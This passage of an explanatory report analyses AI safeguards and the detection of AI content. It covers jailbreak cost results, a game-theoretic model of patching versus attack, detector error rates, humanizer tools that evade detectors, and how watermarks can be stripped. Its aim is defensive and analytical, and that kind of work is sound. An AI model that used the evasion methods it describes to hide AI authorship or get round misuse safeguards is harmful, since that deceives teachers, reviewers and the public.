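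More recent results vary widely between companies. The research organisation FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI could not break the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but got past those of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 for less than $300 each. All four companies can draw on the same public research, so the gap suggests that the two with weaker safeguards could have done better. It is good news that two models withstood the attacks, but, as with the failed attempts of Anderson's tiger teams, the result depends on who was attacking and for how long.

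Seven hours of an expert's time might cost £1,000, which would deter a curious teenager but not a government. The attacker also has to pay only once if the method keeps working and can be shared. But an attacker who needs thousands of attempts gives the company many chances to notice and close the account. As long as one capable model is cheap to misuse, many attackers will use that one instead.

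### When can repair outpace attack?

If every defence has holes, developers have to find and mend them faster than attackers can use them. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out when this can succeed. They start with an attack surface, the set of all the attacks that a system is exposed to, and suppose that it contains a fixed number *N*. They then assume three things:

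- In every round of testing, the defenders have at least some chance *ε* of finding any given attack that is still open.
- They repair whatever they find before the next round.
- Later updates never undo a repair.

The probability that at least one attack is still open after *t* rounds is then at most *N*(1 − *ε*)ᵗ, which shrinks towards zero as *t* grows. If *ε* is 1 per cent, the defenders can be 95 per cent sure of having closed all of 1,000 attacks after about 990 rounds, and all of a million attacks after only about 1,680.

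Keeping *ε* that high is difficult. If each round tries one attack chosen at random from a million, *ε* is one in a million, and the defenders should expect to need 14 million rounds. Repairs that work against a family of similar attacks help most. If each repair blocks 1,000 attacks, the expected number of rounds falls to about 7,500. Mozilla's change to the design of Firefox was a repair of this kind.

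The answer changes if the attack surface grows, as it does when a model accepts longer conversations or gets new tools. Suppose new features make two more attacks possible each week, and the developers block the oldest open one each week. They block attack number 500 in week 500, so no attack stays open forever, but by then 500 of the 1,000 attacks are still open. Majumdar and Chavan prove the general result that defenders can eventually close every particular attack and still have at least one open at every moment, which is all an attacker needs.

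The other assumptions are optimistic too. Further training can weaken a model's earlier safety training, so repairs don't always last. Developers also can't easily tell whether a repair has worked when the model's answers vary. By the rule of three, they would need to see the same attack fail 3,000 times in a row to be confident that it now succeeds less than once in 1,000 attempts. Majumdar and Chavan show that repairs which sometimes fail only slow the process, as long as a failed repair doesn't undo an earlier one.

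Defenders don't have to close everything if they can make attacks unprofitable. Let *m* be the rate at which defenders find a flaw before anyone uses it, and *μ* the rate at which they repair it once an attacker is using it. The attacker earns *v* for each day that the flaw stays usable, finds flaws at a rate *r* for each unit of effort, and pays *c* for that unit. In the model, a rational attacker gives up when

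*m* × *μ* ≥ *v* × *r* / *c*.

In Majumdar and Chavan's main example, *m* and *μ* both start at 1 and the right-hand side is 4, so attackers keep trying and succeed half the time. The defenders can deter them by doubling both rates or by making flaws four times as hard to find. AISI's 40-fold increase would be more than enough. But these numbers are illustrations, not estimates from real attacks, and a government that badly wants something has a very large *v*.

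The model also assumes that an attacker's gain grows with the time a flaw stays open. This is true of a thief who quietly copies a company's data through its AI assistant every day. But someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs only one good answer, and they still have it if the flaw is fixed the next morning.

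## Can AI-generated output be detected reliably?

A detector is a method for judging whether AI produced a piece of content. A teacher marking essays has only the text to examine, and can't test or control the models that students may have used. How well a detector works depends largely on whether the person behind the content is trying to hide the use of AI. A shopkeeper who pastes a chatbot's product description onto a website usually isn't trying to hide it, but a student who expects a check may be. The student can run the essay through a detector before handing it in, much as virus writers test their work on virus scanners.

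### How often trained detectors are wrong

Most commercial detectors are classifiers. Their developers collect passages that people wrote, have language models write similar ones, and train another model to give the AI passages higher scores. The detector flags any text that scores above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false accusations but lets more AI text through.

According to Epoch AI, the detector GPTZero measures how surprising a text's word choices are and how much that varies, because models tend to choose more predictable words than people do. Another detector, Pangram, doesn't use this measure. Instead, its maker repeatedly retrains it on human passages that are easy to mistake for AI.

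To measure the false positive rate, testers need text that they know people wrote, so they use text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Three recent tests did this:

- Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, used 1,992 passages from before 2020, including news, novels and product reviews, and had four models write counterparts. They also put the AI passages through StealthGPT, a "humanizer", which rewrites AI text to get it past detectors.
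- Epoch AI used 495 passages by 99 well-known writers and the detectors available in June 2026. Three newer models wrote on similar topics, once from a short prompt and once in imitation of a writer after reading five of that writer's passages.
- Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, used 642 abstracts of research papers, 306 of them from 2013–15. A model revised each abstract and also wrote a new one from the article. They then put everything through another humanizer, Undetectable AI.

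| Mistake | Text | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged human text | Mixed passages | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| | Well-known writers | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| | Abstracts from 2013–15 | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| Missed plain AI text | Mixed passages | 1.3–2.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 2.7–37% |
| | Short prompts | 0% | 1% | 0.3% |
| | New abstracts | 3% | 15–16% | Not tested |
| Missed disguised AI text | Mixed passages after StealthGPT | Very few | About half or more | 5–21% |
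| | Imitations of well-known writers | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| | Abstracts after Undetectable AI | 97–98% | 96% | Not tested |

The best detectors are very good at recognising undisguised AI text, but others are very poor. A free detector in Jabarian and Imas's test, trained on the output of a much older model, flagged 95 per cent of the human passages as AI-written at the middle threshold. The University of Florida's *Watching the detectors* (2026) describes a test of five commercial detectors on about 6,000 research papers from before ChatGPT and AI-written versions of them. Two of the five did well, but across the whole group false positive rates ran from 0.05 to 68.6 per cent, and the share of AI versions missed ran from 0.3 to 99.6 per cent.

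Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human passages, but by the rule of three that result is consistent with a true false positive rate of up to 0.15 per cent, or 150 false accusations in 100,000 honest essays. The three tests didn't include student essays or measure the rate separately for people writing in a second language, and it could be higher for either.

### When the writer disguises the text

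Pangram detected nearly everything that StealthGPT had rewritten in 2025 and almost nothing that Undetectable AI had rewritten in 2026. The passages and versions differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show that a detector's success against one rewriting tool is weak evidence that it will succeed against another. Nasr and colleagues found the same problem with defences against misuse, which did well against known attacks and badly against attacks designed to defeat them.

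Pangram's maker can train the next version on Undetectable AI's output, and Undetectable AI can then change its method. Jabarian and Imas expect this arms race and recommend regular public audits. Karr and colleagues didn't check whether the rewritten abstracts kept their scientific meaning, which matters because getting past a detector is of little use to a student if the essay no longer makes sense.

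Simpler disguises work less often, but they take almost no effort. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram missed only 1 per cent of the imitated fiction but 25 per cent of the imitated scientific writing. It missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages written by Google's Gemini.

The Florida researchers made the detectors much less reliable just by asking the model to use more complex vocabulary. Karr and colleagues, by contrast, found that texts with more long and academic words tended to get higher AI scores. But they pooled human and AI text, so their correlation doesn't show what happens when somebody adds long words to a particular passage.

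### What a flag is worth

Suppose AI wrote 50 of 1,000 essays, and a detector catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It flags 45 AI essays and, on average, 9.5 human ones, so about one accusation in six is false. That share changes a great deal with the circumstances:

| Situation | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
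| As above | 45 | 9.5 | 17% |
| AI wrote only 5 of the essays | 4.5 | 9.95 | 69% |
| The false positive rate is 0.1% | 45 | 0.95 | 2% |
| All 50 AI essays went through a humanizer, and the detector catches 4% | 2 | 9.5 | 83% |

In the last row, honest students wrote most of the essays the detector flags, although its false positive rate is still 1 per cent. A disciplinary panel therefore needs to know how common AI essays are and how often students disguise them, but it usually knows neither.

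The false positive rate also depends on how an institution interprets the detector's labels. GPTZero labels each text "AI", "mixed" or "human", with a confidence level. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero's false positive rate is very low if only confident "AI" labels count, but about ten times as high if "mixed" and less confident labels count as well. Applicants also submit several essays. If each submitted eight and the false positive rate were 1 per cent per essay, up to 8 per cent of honest applicants would have at least one flagged. The true figure would probably be lower, because the same few people would tend to be flagged repeatedly, which is worse for them.

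A detector too unreliable for judging one student can still measure how common AI writing is in a large group. In the example, it flags 5.45 per cent of all essays. Subtracting the 1 per cent false positive rate and dividing by 0.89, the difference between the catch rate and the false positive rate, gives the true share, 5 per cent. This works only if the catch rate is known, and disguised text makes that rate uncertain.

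Patrick Traynor, one of the Florida researchers, seems to overstate the difficulty of measuring how much academic work AI wrote when he says that "we actually don't have tools to measure any of that". NeurIPS (2026), a large AI research conference, used Pangram on the position papers submitted to it, which argue for a point of view. The share with a score of at least 90 per cent rose from 11.9 per cent in 2025 to 42.7 per cent in 2026. None of 159 papers from another conference in 2022 reached 50 per cent. The exact share written by AI is uncertain, but false positives can hardly explain so large a rise.

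### Writing with some help from AI

NeurIPS allowed the use of AI in position papers only for copy-editing and similar small changes. This rule is harder to enforce than a complete ban because the detector has to distinguish between kinds of help.

Pangram divides a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words and scores the paper by the percentage of windows it flags. A paper that scores 100 per cent can therefore contain many sentences written by humans. The organisers switched to windows of about 100 words, which cut the share of papers scoring at least 90 per cent from 42.7 to 12.7 per cent. The smaller windows also made the detector less sensitive. Of ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT, only seven still scored at least 90 per cent.

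NeurIPS then rejected 178 submissions, normally without appeal. For another 123, it asked the authors for evidence, such as drafts from before they used AI. Of the 178, 77 had scored at least 90 per cent. The rest had lower scores and another factor that counted against them. For 22 papers with a score of at least 50 per cent, that factor was that the authors had declared that they hadn't used AI or had made no declaration.

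That last rule is hard to defend for authors who declared no use, because an honest author whom the detector had wrongly flagged would have made the same declaration. At a threshold of 50 per cent, the detector produced no false positives in the 159 papers from 2022. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is consistent with a false positive rate of nearly 2 per cent.

NeurIPS asked a model to proofread ten passages and make small local corrections, and the detector Pangram flagged none of the results. Karr and colleagues asked a model to improve the prose of abstracts and make it sound more human. Pangram flagged 64 per cent of the revised abstracts from 2013–15 and 80 per cent of the recent ones. The different instructions probably explain much of the difference, but ten passages are too few to rule out a 25 per cent flag rate for light edits.

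An author who openly uses a model to polish an abstract is therefore far more likely to be flagged than one who uses a humanizer. Karr and colleagues conclude that a detector's score should never be the only evidence of misconduct, and that institutions should look at drafts and ask authors to explain their work. Drafts are better evidence because they show where the ideas came from, which a detector can't determine.

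Karr and colleagues also think the detectors treat academic fields unevenly, since Pangram flagged 27 per cent of recent theology abstracts and 2 per cent of recent chemistry ones. But greater use of AI in theology seems a likelier explanation, because Pangram flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013–15. If theologians' ordinary vocabulary were the problem, Pangram should have flagged some of those too.

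### A limit that applies to every detector

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan et al., 2023) proves a limit on how well any detector can perform, including detectors not yet invented.

AUROC measures how well a detector separates AI text from human text. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

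The total variation distance, TV, measures how different AI-generated text is from human-written text. It is the largest difference, over all collections of possible texts, between the probability that the AI produces a text in the collection and the probability that a person does. TV is 0 if the AI writes exactly as people do, and 1 if no text could come from both.

1. The texts that a detector flags are one such collection. So the share of AI text it catches can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV.
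2. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the share caught against the false positive rate. The best possible curve starts at TV, rises in a straight line to 1 and stays there.
3. The area under that curve gives the limit: AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If TV is 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. By step 1, a detector with a false positive rate of 1 per cent could then catch at most 21 per cent of the AI text.

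The proof doesn't show that TV is small. Pangram's lowest AUROC in Jabarian and Imas's main test was 0.998, so TV must have been at least 0.93 for that text. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that people who want to evade detection can use better models to imitate human writing more closely, which reduces TV. That is plausible, but better models don't necessarily write more like people, because companies train them to be useful rather than to pass as human. The results with Undetectable AI don't prove that TV was small either, since a different detector might still have distinguished those texts from human writing.

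Chakraborty and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that a detector often has more than one sample to work with. Suppose a phrase appears in 60 per cent of a model's paragraphs and 40 per cent of people's. With one paragraph, TV is 0.2 and the detector is as poor as the one described above. In 100 paragraphs, the model would use the phrase in about 60 and a person in about 40. A detector with a threshold of 50 would be wrong about 2 per cent of the time, and TV would be about 0.96. In general, TV approaches 1 exponentially as the number of independent samples grows.

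NeurIPS found that Pangram detected less of the text in the ten papers by ChatGPT when it used shorter windows. It flagged 100 per cent of the windows at the default length, 91 per cent at about 100 words and 62 per cent at about 50.

The reply is convincing for an account that posts hundreds of reviews, all from the same source. It helps less with a student who uses AI for one essay out of ten, because the student wrote the other nine. The paragraphs within an essay also aren't independent, so 100 of them contain less information than the calculation assumes. If a disguise makes AI text statistically identical to human text, TV stays at 0 however many samples there are.

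### Watermarks

Instead of looking for accidental differences, a developer can add one deliberately. A watermark is a statistical pattern in generated content that readers don't notice but that somebody with the key can recognise. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues described a simple method for text in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). (Models choose fragments of text, but whole words make the explanation easier.)

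1. Before each word, the software uses a secret key and the preceding word to divide the vocabulary into two lists. A share γ of the words goes on the "green" list.
2. It makes the green words slightly more likely. If only one word fits, the model still chooses that one.
3. To check a text of *T* words, a detector with the key rebuilds the lists and counts the green words, *g*. Unmarked text should contain about γ*T* of them.

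The detector then calculates how far the count is from what chance would produce:

*z* = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

Suppose half the vocabulary is green for each word, and 140 of 200 words are green. Then *z* = (140 − 100)/√50 ≈ 5.7. Unmarked text would score that high about once in 100 million times.

If someone replaces the second half of the text, the first half still has about 70 green words and the new half has about 50 by chance. The total of 120 lowers *z* to 2.8, which unmarked text reaches about once in 400 times, too often to justify an accusation. Replacing 100 words scattered at random weakens the watermark more, because each green list depends on the preceding word. Only about a quarter of the words would then be original and follow an original word, so the expected count falls to 110 and *z* to 1.4.

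Length helps here as well. An 800-word text with its second half replaced would have about 480 green words, and *z* would be back at 5.7.

The main advantage over a trained detector is that the developer can calculate the false positive rate mathematically, without collecting samples of human writing. But a match shows only that the model chose many of the words, so a student's own essay would also match if the model had translated it into English.

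Making green words more likely changes what the model writes. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in *Nature* in 2024, can avoid this. It draws several candidate words using the model's usual probabilities, then chooses one using scores calculated from the key and the preceding words. Averaged over all possible keys, each word is as likely as before. To test whether users noticed a difference, Google DeepMind watermarked some of its Gemini chatbot's responses and compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for nearly 20 million responses. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the ratings showed no statistically significant difference, and people who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality.

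The trial is good evidence that the watermark doesn't annoy users, though thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a crude measure of writing quality. It didn't test whether the watermark survives attempts to remove it.

Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text for Claude. The watermark is weak wherever the model has little choice of words, as in computer code, factual statements or a proofread text that is almost entirely in the author's own words. Detection also requires a reasonably long text. A 50-word passage with 70 per cent green words would have a *z* of only 2.8 under the green-list method.

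### Can a watermark withstand removal?

Anthropic expects the mark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. It adds that a completely rewritten text may no longer count as AI-generated. That is reasonable if a person rewrote the text, but not if another model did.

A watermark is called strong if nobody can remove it without making the content noticeably worse. In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Zhang, Edelman and colleagues proved that no watermarking scheme can be strong under two assumptions. The first is that the attacker can judge whether an altered version is still a good answer. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality and that, over many rounds, could lead to almost any other good answer.

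After enough such changes, the text is close to a random choice from all the good answers. A detector that still flagged it would have to flag a large share of all good answers, including ones people wrote, so its false positive rate would be unacceptable. The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of how the watermark works.

The assumptions are plausible for an essay, which can be written well in a great many ways. They are less plausible for a short factual answer, but that has little room for a watermark. The proof allows for many rounds of changes, so it doesn't show that removing a watermark is easy. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, points out that someone who doesn't know which words carry the mark has to change many of them, which may make the text worse. Watermarks can therefore be useful against people who paste AI output without editing it,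 even though they can't stop a determined attacker.

### Signed records of where a file came from

Pictures and documents can carry a provenance record, which is signed data about where the file came from and how it was changed. The most widely used standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Camera makers, photo-editing programs and AI companies use it.

The record depends on a digital signature. The program that makes the file calculates a short fingerprint of the contents and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the record and whether the contents have changed since. A forger without the secret key can't produce a valid signature in the company's name.

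But a valid signature doesn't make the statement true. If someone photographs a screen showing an AI-generated picture, the camera can correctly record that it took a photograph.

A missing record proves very little. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists several ordinary ways to lose one, including converting the file, saving it again and taking a screenshot. Suppose a collection contains 500 genuine photographs and 500 AI pictures, and 490 of the photographs and 450 of the AI pictures have no record. A picture without a record then has about a 48 per cent chance of being AI-generated, compared with 50 per cent for a picture chosen at random from the collection.

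A missing record is more suspicious when there was good reason to expect one. If a news agency signs every photograph it publishes and keeps the records intact on its website, an unsigned picture posted there under the agency's name deserves suspicion. Honest sources can use records to prove that their material is genuine, which is easier than getting dishonest sources to label theirs.

### Models that nobody has to mark

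A text watermark usually comes from the software that picks the words, not from the model itself. When a company runs the model on its own servers, users can't turn the watermark off, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it with software that doesn't add one. A developer can try to train the watermark into the model's weights instead, but users can then train the model further, which may weaken or remove it.

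Any marking scheme covers only part of what AI produces. Suppose AI wrote 50 of 1,000 essays, and 30 of those carry a mark that a checker can find. The checker can't distinguish the other 20 from the 950 essays written by people. If students learn that their university checks for marks, those who want to cheat will switch to unmarked models, so the checker will find fewer than 30 the following year.

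Anthropic's watermark key also can't identify text from another company's model, so a university would need access to each company's detector. Anthropic currently offers its text detector only to selected organisations, including educational institutions, regulators, news media and fact-checkers.

### What European law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply generative AI systems, to mark the text, images, audio and video their systems produce in a machine-readable form. Deployers, the people and organisations that use the systems, must visibly label deepfakes and certain published texts.

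These duties began on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amendment from the previous month, gave providers whose systems were already on the market until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. That period has ended, as Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, so the marking duty now covers older systems too. Providers that don't comply risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

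The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes a voluntary code that helps companies show that they comply with the Act. The code adds no duties beyond those in the Act, and it calls for marking that is effective, robust and reliable only "as far as technically feasible". The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) says the code generally calls for providers to use several layers of marking. Several layers are useful because a screenshot that destroys a picture's signed record may leave its watermark intact.

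About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. Search Engine Journal lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among those that signed the part for providers. It reports that OpenAI had earlier dropped its own plan for watermarks after a survey in which almost 30 per cent of ChatGPT users said they would use it less. A company that watermarks its text may lose customers to competitors that don't, and a rule for everyone in the market removes much of that disadvantage.

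Critics of the rules argue that any watermark that influences word choice must make the writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replies that quality suffers only in very short texts (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). The drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, after discussing it with the major providers. The Gemini trial supports Bontcheva on the general point, but with this threshold many reviews and social media posts may be too short to carry a mark.

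Another gap in Anthropic's implementation is that text from six older Claude models may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes the settings that control how the model chooses among likely words. Fining a company is also much easier than identifying an anonymous person who runs a downloaded model without marking its output.

The duty to label text visibly is narrower than the duty to mark it. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains that the labeling duty generally applies only to text published to inform the public about certain matters of public interest. Even then, no label is needed if people have genuinely reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper therefore doesn't have to tell readers that Claude drafted an article if an editor has reviewed it and the newspaper takes legal responsibility for it, although the article may still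 carry Claude's watermark.
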